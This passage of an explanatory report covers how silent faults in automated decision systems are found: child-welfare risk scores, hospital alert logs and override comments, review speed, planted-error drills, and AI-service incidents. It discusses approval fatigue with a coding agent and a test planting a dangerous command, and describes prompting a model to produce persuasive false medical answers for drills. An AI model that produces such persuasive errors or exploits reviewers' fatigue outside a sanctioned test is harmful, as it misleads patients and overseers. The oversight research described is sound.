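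Workers had other reasons to disagree with the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes later research on the same tool in which workers' overrides reduced racial disparities in its recommendations. The 2022 revision shows a similar pattern. The tool alone would have screened in 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of the rest, compared with 62% and 53% when workers decided. These comparisons come at least partly from the period of the fault, so it may have affected them.

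### Correcting a case and diagnosing a system

A worker can correct a case by judging that family well, but diagnosing the system requires noticing that many wrong scores share a cause. Suppose a worker knows that a father has been in jail and sees a surprisingly low score. The tool might have lost the jail record, or counted it but given it little weight. Workers saw only the score, so they could not tell which had happened. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have led workers to trust the display and stop checking the original records.

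Workers did suspect that some scores were wrong. In a survey during the tool's first seven months, 72% said that a score occasionally seemed inaccurate and another 11% said this happened a moderate amount of the time, according to the department's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019). Some told a supervisor or contacted technical staff. Others just checked the available data, which could correct the case without alerting anyone to the fault. Many of their doubts arose because the tool didn't account for a family's circumstances, a weakness it would have had even with perfect data. The county later gave workers a way to report surprising scores, and its slides list an "Enhanced WTF button" among the changes in version 2.

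The workers' good judgment may have helped to hide the fault. After the tool's launch, the share of investigated cases that the county accepted for services rose from 14% to 17%, and the share that led it to reopen an earlier case rose from 11% to 16%. A manager watching those outcomes would have concluded that the tool was working. Fortune (2023) reported that families and their lawyers cannot see the scores, so complaints were unlikely to reveal the fault either.

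No published account appears to explain how the county discovered the fault. The department's managers had reviewed monthly quality reports since launch, but analysts had to spot unusual inputs by hand. Tracing an error was slow because the system saved too few of its intermediate calculations.

A simple check of the inputs could have found the zeros much sooner. Suppose a yes-or-no fact is normally "yes" for 40% of calls, and the fault cuts this to 30%. The hotline received about 1,000 relevant referrals a month, so one week of calls would show a drop of about three standard deviations. The baseline would come from the historical data used to build the model, so the check would work even if the fault was present from the first day. By 2019 the county was developing automatic alerts for such changes. The county could also rescore a sample of calls a few weeks later, when the records are complete,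 and compare the results with the scores workers saw.

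## Hospital alert logs: firing rates, overrides and written comments

Allegheny County's tool showed about 55 flags a month, whereas a large hospital runs hundreds of automatic alerts. The hospital's records system logs each time an alert appears on a clinician's screen, or "fires", and what the clinician did next. Most of these alerts are fixed rules, not learned models. A typical rule suggests a lead test for any two-year-old who has not had one in the past six months, and it stays the same until somebody edits it. The logs therefore can't show how a learned model decays, but they can show how silent faults are discovered when busy people see a system's outputs every day.

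### Four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four faulty alerts at this Boston hospital. One reminded doctors to test the thyroid of patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but they would not have been due a reminder for a year. The fault therefore had no visible effect for the first year, and then alerts slowly declined as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug. In February 2013 one of the researchers was demonstrating the system when the alert failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next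 day.

The lead-test alert for two-year-olds failed more abruptly. Somebody, apparently by accident, added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status without specifying which values would meet them. The system treated both conditions as false for every child, so the alert did not fire for 850 days. The alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working.

Two more faults produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade that included a code cleanup that was not supposed to change anything, the system suggested mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other case, a drug-classification service stopped classifying any drug as an antiplatelet (a drug that prevents clots) after a server restart, so an alert recommended antiplatelets for heart patients who were already taking them.

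| Fault | How long it lasted | Estimated missing or extra alerts | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test: drug code changed | Over three years | 9,774 missing | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test: stray conditions added | 850 days | 176,708 missing | Researchers saw a gap in a chart |
| All reminders: software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra | Many users reported it at once |
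| Antiplatelets: classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra | Users reported it almost at once |

To estimate how many alerts should have fired, the researchers fitted a straight line to the days before and after each fault, with an adjustment for weekends:

$$\text{expected alerts per day} = a + b \times \text{date} + c \times \text{weekend}$$

Here "weekend" is 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 otherwise. They added up the expected alerts for the days of the fault and compared the total with the log. For the thyroid alert, the line predicted 33,293 alerts and the log recorded 23,519. The number of patients affected was smaller than the number of missing alerts, because the same alert can fire many times for one person. The estimate assumes that the trend would have stayed linear for more than three years. The method cannot raise an alarm, because someone must first identify which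 days were normal.

Users complained about the antiplatelet alert almost immediately, but the teams took weeks to trace the problem to the classification service, because the rule itself was correct. The lead alert's failure was harder to reconstruct. The log that staff kept by hand of their edits showed no change to the rule since 2006, and a software error had garbled the automatic log. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to see the rule before and after it failed, and they never learned why someone had changed it.

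### Why nobody complains about a missing alert

Clinicians can often tell when an alert that interrupts them is wrong. When an alert is missing, the screen looks just as it would for a patient who needs nothing. To notice the lead fault, a paediatrician would have had to remember both that the test was due and that an alert normally appears for it, but a paediatrician who remembers the test will probably just order it.

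Hospital override records have the same gap as Allegheny County's, because nobody can override an alert that never appears. While the thyroid alert was failing, the alerts that still fired were correct, so doctors had no new reason to dismiss them.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes a clearer example. A hospital used an outside service to judge whether the scans that doctors ordered were appropriate. For four days, a connection fault stopped the service's answers from reaching the hospital, and an alert that normally fired over 1,000 times a day did not fire. Nobody complained, but an automatic monitor caught the fault because the alert count had dropped to zero.

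That case is one of 68 faults that the researchers collected from 14 American health care organisations. Users reported 37 of them, reviews of firing logs uncovered 17, and reviews of the reasons clinicians gave for overriding alerts uncovered five. These shares are not a fair measure of each method, because most of the cases came from interviews, in which staff could describe only faults they already knew about, and the researchers then searched some of the logs themselves. In 33 cases a rule fired when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. More than half of the 68 rules had been faulty since they went live, so their logs held no fault-free period for comparison.

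Even when users notice a malfunction, the people who could fix it may not hear about it. At Brigham and Women's, Wright and colleagues found that clinicians often knew about malfunctions that software developers and safety managers were mostly unaware of. In a survey published with the cases, 27 of 29 medical information officers said their organisations had had such malfunctions.

### Charting how often each alert fires

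After the thyroid fault, the Brigham researchers drew a chart for each of the hospital's 201 active alerts, and the gap in the lead alert stood out immediately. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) used the same method for 226 rules at a hospital in Oregon, with up to five years of data. One researcher picked out 21 rules with odd patterns from the charts. The team confirmed faults in four, found innocent explanations for eight and never explained the other nine.

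Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four faults. An alert about a blood thinner dropped from 60–100 firings a month to fewer than ten after pharmacists updated a drug list. A flu vaccination reminder stayed off for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave. A reminder to record cancer patients' height stopped when the hospital retired the department code it depended on. The fourth rule, for heart patients, began firing at least twice as often on the day someone edited it, although the edit should have reduced the alerts. The staff involved could not explain the rise.

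The researchers also tested whether control charts could replace visual inspection. For counts like these, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, so an alert that averages 100 firings a month should normally stay between 70 and 130. The researchers checked the charts for single points outside three standard deviations and for three subtler patterns, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the average. Only 154 of the 226 rules had a history stable enough to chart.

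Among those 154 rules, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 that had looked odd to the researcher and 44 that had looked normal. The published sensitivity of 95% and precision of 29% therefore measure agreement with the researcher's visual judgment, not how well the charts find faults. Nobody investigated the 44, so some may have been faulty. Many were probably false alarms, because chance alone puts eight points in a row on one side of the average in about a fifth of charts with 60 monthly points.

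Working out what an odd pattern means is harder than detecting it, so better statistics may not be the main need. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* compares six statistical methods, all of which found the known faults in four alert systems. In Oregon, some of the nine unexplained changes were up to five years old, and the records system had overwritten earlier versions of the rules. Kassakian and colleagues think these changes would have been much easier to explain in near real time. They estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will find one or two faults a year, so the number of investigations should be manageable if the charts do not raise too many false alarms.

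Firing charts could also help detect drift in learned models, as the jump in sepsis alerts at Michigan suggests, but the change may be slow. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found that alerts from three learned models rose only slightly over several years at one hospital. False alarms also rose, while the models ranked patients about as well as before.

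### Why clinicians override alerts that work

A high override rate is normal in hospitals. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, which could mean either that clinicians receive too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, or that they gradually stop responding to alerts they see repeatedly.

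Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The results favoured overload. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each reminder. They also accepted fewer when a larger share of their reminders were repeats for the same patient within the year. About a quarter of reminders were such repeats. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time. If the link with volume is causal, a hospital can raise the override rate of a good alert by adding another one. For example, one more reminder per visit would cut acceptance of a reminder from 20% to 14% and raise its override rate from 80% to 86%.

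The override rate can also climb without any obvious change to the system. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tracked 2.7 million drug alerts over 18 months at a hospital in Seoul. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them, and the rate began to climb after the first year. The average doctor's rate was about five percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, although the hospital had made only minor revisions and routine database updates. With roughly 150,000 alerts a month, chance would move the overall rate by only about an eighth of a percentage point, so a control chart would have flagged the rise. The researchers suggest that doctors had become familiar with the alerts and tired of them. But the number of alerts also rose over the same period, which would fit the overload explanation from New York.

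Many overrides are reasonable. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient, so they were acting on the warning even though the log recorded an override. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026), a review, notes that an override can also reflect a duplicate message or a known exception, and advises managers not to rely on a single override rate.

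Bad timing and legal requirements also lead to overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode the most common one 99% of the time. It told doctors to check a new patient's home medicines, but it could fire before the pharmacists had done their part of the check. Other alerts existed mainly to satisfy regulators.

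Override rates this high make a faulty alert hard to notice, because clinicians override correct alerts almost as often as wrong ones. One alert studied in *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) warned of low or missing potassium readings in patients taking a heart drug. It also fired when the laboratory had stored a word such as "hemolyzed" (a damaged blood sample) instead of a number. Fixing this fault cut the alerts from 977 a week to 474.

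Suppose such a fault began in an alert that clinicians normally override 90% of the time, and that they overrode all 503 extra alerts. The override rate would rise to 95%, which would probably be noticeable on a chart. If they normally override 99%, the rate would rise only to 99.5%, an increase of about one standard deviation of the ordinary weekly variation. In both cases the number of firings would double, which would be obvious on a chart.

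The Mayo Clinic's screening method used this difference. As well as looking for high override rates, the team plotted how often alerts fired over time and picked out three that had risen sharply. These three had an average override rate of 95.3%, almost the same as the 95.0% for the eight stable alerts at the top of the list. One of the three, which warned staff when a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions, surged in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in the rule and no recent edit. Interviews showed that the hospital had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Most of the overrides came from one site, where many nurses were new and thought that monitoring isolation was somebody else's job. The team recommended sending the alert only to infection-control staff.

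### What clinicians write when they override

Some alerts let the clinician type a reason for overriding. A student at Partners HealthCare, the group that included Brigham and Women's, noticed by chance that some of these comments were angry, and that several of the alerts that provoked them were broken. Aaron and colleagues then systematically examined comments on the 120 rules that had each drawn at least ten in nearly two years. These rules had 36,369 comments in total. One researcher read up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic, and a second researcher reviewed the first's judgments.

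They classified 62 rules as broken, meaning each had fired at least once contrary to its stated logic. Another 13 worked as written but ignored something important in the patient's record. The remaining 45 were sound. The 75 faulty rules made up more than a quarter of the 282 rules that had fired during the study.

Reading every comment takes time, so the researchers tested three ways to rank the rules for review: how often an alert drew a comment, the share of comments with signs of frustration (certain words, phrases and punctuation), and the share of comments that a trained classifier marked as worth investigating.

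They compared the rankings by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that, in a randomly chosen pair of one faulty and one sound rule, the ranking puts the faulty one higher. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The 75 faulty and 45 sound rules form 3,375 such pairs, and the frustration ranking ordered about 2,439 of them correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.723.

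| Ranking | AUC | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| How often alerts drew a comment | 0.487 | 8 |
| Signs of frustration | 0.723 | 16 |
| Trained classifier | 0.738 | 17 |
| Random order (average) | 0.5 | 12 or 13 |

The number of comments was useless as a guide, but the override rate might not be, because the study did not test it. The first ranking divided comments by firings, and clinicians override most alerts without writing anything, so an alert that everyone overrode without comment would score zero.

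The good scores also need a caveat, because the researchers identified the faulty rules by reading comments and then tested whether features of the comments could pick out those same rules. They acknowledge that their rankings predict which rules a reader would investigate, and only indirectly which rules are faulty. They would have counted a broken rule as sound, or left it out of the study, if nobody had complained about it in the comments.

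The comments were good for diagnosing why a rule misfired. One rule kept recommending beta blockers, a class of heart drug, for patients who already took one. A doctor wrote "On carvedilol!!!!!!!", and the investigators found that the drug database filed carvedilol in a separate class that the rule did not check. Another rule called for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, and a commenter pointed out that the cyclosporine was in eye drops, which do not require the test. Comments could also expose rules that had been broken since launch, whose firing charts would look steady.

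### Reading the comments every day

The hospital groups Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt University Medical Center have since made it routine to review override comments daily, as *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes. Each alert also showed a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face, which linked to a separate feedback form. Between January 2019 and June 2022, about 47 million alerts received 623,270 override comments and 2,639 comments through the form.

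Complaints through the links arrived quickly when an analyst's temporary change to an anaesthesia alert went live by mistake. The analyst had set the alert to fire for every adult to make it easier to take a screenshot. The first complaints came within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the alert within four hours of the mistake. Reports through the ordinary help desk arrived later. However, this was another case of too many alerts, which people notice.

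Override comments arrived a day later but could be just as useful, because a single comment could reveal a problem that a statistical test would need many to detect. One clinician wrote that a patient due for heart surgery had already received a beta blocker, and the team found that carvedilol was missing from that alert's drug list as well. Adding it cut the alert's firings by 97%.

Such comments are hard to find among the rest. In a sample of 200 comments from both channels, only 19% reported that an alert was firing inappropriately, while 22% just gave a clinical reason for the override. Some clinicians typed their passwords into the comment box. At Mass General Brigham, the daily review took about an hour, plus up to half an hour for checking patients' records. A frowning face without a comment did not help, because the team could not tell what had annoyed the person.

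Language models can summarise override comments so that staff have less to read. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) compared summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4 and by two physicians of 3,919 comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt. Five experts rated the summaries without knowing who wrote each one. They found GPT-4's more complete, at 3.4 out of 5 against 2.7 for the physicians', and equally accurate. Completeness was still GPT-4's lowest score, which matters because a summary of common reasons can leave out the one comment about carvedilol. The experts judged how useful the summaries seemed, but the study did not test whether the summaries helped anyone find a fault.

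Firing charts and comments therefore work best together. A sudden change in the number of firings shows which alert to examine and roughly when the trouble began, even if the alert has stopped firing and nobody can comment on it. A change in the override rate is a weaker clue, because people may be responding differently to the same alerts. Comments can then reveal the cause, if enough clinicians write them. An analyst who reads "On carvedilol" can open a fixed rule and add the drug. If the alert came from a learned model, the same comment would identify a wrong output, but the analyst would still have to work out what in the data or the training had produced it.

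## Review speed, approval streaks and planted errors

Managers who wonder whether reviewers are still checking outputs often look at review speed, because accepting an output usually records only a click and the time it took. A clinician who overrides an alert may also explain why.

### Denials signed in 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used an algorithm to flag claims for tests and procedures that were not on its list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Flagged claims went to a company doctor for denial. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

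Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patient files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one doctor said, which is 0.2 seconds a claim. So the 1.2-second average probably doesn't show how long anyone looked at a particular claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied nobody care, because the review came after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

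The report on Cigna shows that fast acceptance can be part of how a company designs a job. Cigna had a record of its doctors' speed and used it to track output, sending them a monthly scorecard of how many cases each had cleared. In 2014 it added a nerve test to the list, expecting to turn down about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying. If that entry had been a mistake, doctors who signed without opening the files could hardly have noticed. The report was not a study of drift, though, and nothing in it suggests that Cigna's list got worse. It also doesn't give the share of denials that were wrong.

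### Approval habits with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has better data on how habits change with experience. The AI company studied users of Claude Code, its program that writes and runs code on a person's computer. At the time, the program asked permission before it acted unless users switched to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

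Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who disliked the tool probably gave up long before their 750th session, so part of the difference may come from who stays. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected something, while 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so an interruption isn't always a correction. Like the Cigna report, this was not a study of drift, because Anthropic did not follow users through a known decline in the model.

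The same people can be lax about one kind of decision and strict about another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate and attributed it to "approval fatigue", when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

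Tired users also remove the approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. The record no longer shows streaks of acceptances for these users because they no longer get approval requests. A manager who counts only the remaining clicks would miss the people who check individual actions least.

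### What a rapid streak can mean

Suppose one of the lender's officers accepts 60 applications in a row, each in under ten seconds. Even if the streak is too long to be due to chance, it has at least six possible explanations, and the click record alone is not enough to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Record that would help to distinguish it |
|---|---|
| Inattention | Planted cases: the officer misses errors that colleagues catch |
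| Easy cases | Queue records: the type of each case, and colleagues' times on similar ones |
| Batch processing | Submission log: many decisions share one timestamp or signature |
| Growing skill | Months of results on one type of case: the officer gets faster while the catch rate holds steady |
| Justified trust | Second review of accepted outputs: few turn out to be wrong |
| Checking done elsewhere | Other systems' logs: someone opened the documents or phoned the applicant before the click |

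Several of these can be true at once. An officer may have stopped reading while the model is performing well, and a second review would then find few errors, making the trust look justified. The harm comes later, when the model drifts and the officer misses the new errors. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session. Trusting the program more was reasonable, but these figures don't measure whether the staff would notice if it got worse again.

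### Setting a time limit for each type of case

Finding rapid accept streaks requires a definition of "rapid", and a single time limit for all cases would mostly flag the officers with the easiest work. Researchers who study exams have a similar problem with people who answer too quickly to have read the question. *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked* mentions a rule of thumb of three seconds, which researchers can adapt to how long each question takes to read. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* sets the limit at 10% of the average time for each question, with a maximum of ten seconds.

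If the lender's officers average 40 seconds on a simple renewal, the second rule gives a limit of four seconds. If they average six minutes on an application from a self-employed person, 10% would be 36 seconds, but the maximum lowers the limit to ten seconds. The lender should probably drop the maximum, since an 11-second review would be above the limit even though nobody can read several years of accounts in that time.

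A limit based on the average also fails if everyone rushes. At Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per case, the 10% rule would set the limit at 0.12 seconds, and a doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each, would pass. A lender could avoid this by basing the limit on how long a few careful officers take to review a sample of each type of case, away from the live queue.

A more demanding method uses accuracy to set the time limit. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* describes finding the time below which answers are no better than guesses, such as 25% correct on a question with four options. For a reviewer, guessing means overriding wrong outputs no more often than correct ones. The lender could give officers a mix of outputs known to be right or wrong, sort the results by time taken, and find the point where the catch rate drops to the false override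 rate. This would take hundreds of test cases for each type of application, and some careful officers would still work faster than the limit. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* describes separating hasty answers from real attempts as the field's main challenge for nearly three decades.

Reviewers can also meet a minimum review time by waiting before they click. Colonoscopy provides some evidence on what minimum times achieve. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008) followed 42 specialists after their institution asked them to spend at least seven minutes examining the bowel as they withdrew the colonoscope. Compliance rose from 65% to almost 100% over 23,910 examinations, but the doctors did not find more polyps than before. Some may already have been thorough, and others may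 have just gone more slowly.

In *The Impact of Colonoscopy Quality Control Table on Adenoma Detection Rates*, by contrast, the average withdrawal time rose from 6.4 to 8.3 minutes, and the number of adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) found per patient rose from about 0.47 to 0.73. The doctors also had a quality control table, and the study compared two successive periods, so the extra minutes may not explain the gain. A manager who sees review times lengthen after announcing a limit still has to check whether officers catch more errors.

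### How to plant an error

Planted cases test that directly. The lender first chooses errors that an officer could catch with the information in the file. The missing credit limit that inflated a customer's apparent borrowing would be a good choice if the file showed the true limit. Otherwise, overlooking the error wouldn't show that the officer was inattentive. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, suggest varying the severity of the errors when nobody knows in advance how bad a mistake should be. Missing an obvious error is stronger evidence of over-reliance than missing a subtle one.

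The lender then mixes the altered recommendations into the ordinary queue, in the usual format, at random times and for randomly chosen officers. The software must stop each one before it affects a customer. Whatever the officer clicks, the software records the answer, withdraws the altered recommendation and returns the application with the real one.

If officers override 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. The usual 95% margin of error is

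$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 percentage points, so the true rate is plausibly between 46% and 74%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 370 planted errors.

Planted cases test the officers and cannot detect drift by themselves, but they make the override rate much easier to interpret. In the earlier example, the lender's override rate fell to 4.8%, which seemed reassuring. Suppose officers now catch only 15 of 50 planted errors, or 30%, and a separate test on correct outputs gives a false override rate of 2%. The override formula then gives a model error rate of 10%, with a range of about 7% to 18% because the catch rate is uncertain. Even the bottom of that range is above the 5% that the lender believed normal. However, changing the false override rate by one point would change the 10% estimate by about three points.

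Anthropic ran a large test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. The displayed text was false, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the result to promote an automatic checker that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. Fast, careless testers may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, in which case fatigue explains less of the decline.

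Counting refusals in ordinary work would probably not reveal such a decline. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% would lower the overall refusal rate by only 0.012 percentage points.

### What airports have learned

Many airports plant errors in live work every day. Their threat image projection systems insert stored X-ray pictures of bombs, guns and knives into some images of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of the images. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag's image again with the planted item removed.

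Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. They asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how it grows:

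$$r_2 = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

Here r₁ is the present reliability, and r₂ is the reliability after multiplying the number of images by k. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison. The recommended minimum is 0.8 when a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, and reaching it required 1.71 times as many images, or 159 per screener. By the last half-year, reaching 0.8 required 324 images per screener, because the average catch rate had risen and left less room for screeners to differ. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as a tenth of them each year.

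Buser and colleagues checked screeners' scores on planted images against about 1,200 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items to the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's planted-image score, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 1.5 times as high. But screeners caught planted items more often than real ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that they would find 90% of real bombs. Planted-image scores are safer for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real items screeners catch.

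One reason for the gap is that some planted images look artificial. A bomb may be placed so that it seems to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or it may lie at an odd angle among neatly aligned objects. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 planted images to 83 screeners. Odd alignment, which affected about one image in six, made items easier to spot, while odd placement made no clear difference. They estimate that fixing the alignment problem would raise the share of planted items that screeners miss only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Both problems were much rarer in packed bags than among loose items in a tray, so they recommend projecting onto moderately cluttered bags. A lender could likewise plant its errors in full, untidy applications instead of inventing simple ones.

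If the lender planted errors only on quiet mornings, it would probably overestimate its reviewers' catch rate. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners under a high workload began to miss more planted items after ten minutes.

Experience at airports shows that an organisation can plant errors at scale without halting live work, and that the resulting scores have predictive value. Loan officers face a further difficulty because they must both notice a model's error and reject its recommendation. The screeners in the four-year study did not have to contradict a machine to report a threat, because their X-ray machines had no automated explosive detection.

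### Reliance drills

Hunter and colleagues propose testing this with a reliance drill, in which an organisation secretly makes an AI system's advice worse and watches whether the user follows it. In their example, doctors use an AI assistant to draft emails to patients. In perhaps one email in 1,000, the assistant would insert a small but important medical mistake. The email system would block sending during the drill, and a doctor who tried to send the draft would get an immediate warning. Repeated failures might lead to a training course.

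An organisation could plant errors by editing the advice by hand or by instructing a language model to produce them. In one demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was told to give a false answer to a medical question and make the explanation as convincing as possible, and it named the wrong heart defect. This method takes little effort, but errors caused by drift are not normally designed to persuade. The students tested by Jones and colleagues gave in more readily to an assistant that argued its case, so drills that use deliberately persuasive errors may underestimate how many ordinary errors people would catch.

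Failing a drill does not prove over-reliance either. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Most of the dermatologists' mistakes after wrong advice, for example, happened because the cases were difficult. An organisation therefore needs to know how its reviewers do on similar cases without the model.

Reliance drills remain a proposal. The paper outlines a trial with about 150 medical students. One group would answer questions alone, another would have AI help, and a third would have AI help with one or two planted mistakes, plus feedback. Comparing the last two groups would show whether drills reduce over-reliance or make people reject good advice. Anthropic's experiment measured how often people missed a planted error, but did not test whether learning they had missed one made them more careful.

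### A second look at accepted outputs

People can plant only the errors they have thought of. Officers who reliably spot a missing credit limit may still miss a fault that nobody has imagined, such as the zeros in Allegheny County's scores. Random second review can find such faults. The lender draws a random sample of accepted applications and gives each to another officer, who sees neither the model's recommendation nor the first officer's decision. Otherwise, the second officer might follow the same wrong advice.

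Anthropic used a less informative second look, in which a model re-examined coding sessions that a safety system had already flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checking. These figures cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is overall, because the sessions were not a random sample. The model also could not find harm in sessions that the safety system had missed.

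A second officer will also make mistakes. Suppose, as before, that officers working alone would disagree with 65% of wrong recommendations and 6% of correct ones. At baseline, about 2% of accepted outputs are wrong, so the second officer would disagree with about seven of every 100 accepted applications, and only one or two of those disagreements would involve a real error. After the model's errors double and the first officers become less careful, there would be about ten disagreements, nearly five of them involving real errors. Someone senior therefore has to settle the disagreements, or they will be a weak signal. The errors that the first officer missed are probably harder to spot than average, so the second officer would catch fewer of them than these figures suggest.

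This makes second review a laborious way to measure a catch rate. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the lender would have to re-examine about 1,000 outputs, including overridden ones, to find 50 natural errors, even with perfect second reviewers. Planting 50 errors takes far less work. The lender can use both methods, and plant copies of any new kind of error that the second reviewers find.

### What it costs the people under test

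Employees may resent being tricked. Hunter and colleagues worry that drills could make people anxious or drive them to unmonitored online AI tools. They suggest explaining the purpose after each drill and monitoring morale. They compare drills with the fake scam emails that many companies send their staff. Telling staff about the programme doesn't seem to ruin it, since the airport's screeners knew that planted images were used to measure them.

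Resentment is more justified if managers punish people on thin evidence. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. If the lender planted errors at the airport's rate of 2.9%, each officer would see about two a week and would take nearly a year to see 100. Screeners needed an average of 214 images each over the four years for a score reliable enough to justify compulsory retraining, and a loan officer would take about two years to see that many. The whole office would see 50 planted errors in little more than a week, so the lender can measure its overall catch rate quickly and has little reason to name individuals.

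That rate also adds little work, about two repeated applications per officer each week. Planting one error in every 1,000 cases, as in the email example, would add less, but the office would then need about eight months to collect 50.

Tests can also change the behaviour they measure. People miss more threats when threats are rare, so planting threat images may keep screeners more alert. This helps while the programme runs, but the measured catch rate may not hold after it stops. Officers might also start rejecting good recommendations for fear of a trap. The lender can check for this by including outputs known to be correct. Airport researchers warn of the opposite problem, in which a screener learns that nothing was planted in a bag and wrongly assumes the bag is safe.

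In some jobs, showing a reviewer a false recommendation is too dangerous, even briefly. Hunter and colleagues propose letting some doctors suspend drills during emergencies and restricting nuclear command drills to training simulations. Simulations are less realistic than drills during live work. Lenders have less need for them because they can hold a loan decision for a few minutes while the officer looks again.

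## Incident reports from AI services: complaints that found the fault but not the cause

General AI services such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT usually have no formal override. People who dislike an answer ask again, click a thumbs-down button or complain on a public forum. They see each output within seconds, so their complaints can arrive far sooner than those of the lender's customers, who waited six weeks.

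Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of several periods when their services got worse. The accounts give start dates, which are hard to find for most deployed models. But each company was explaining its own mistakes, and outsiders cannot check most of the figures.

### Three faults in August 2025

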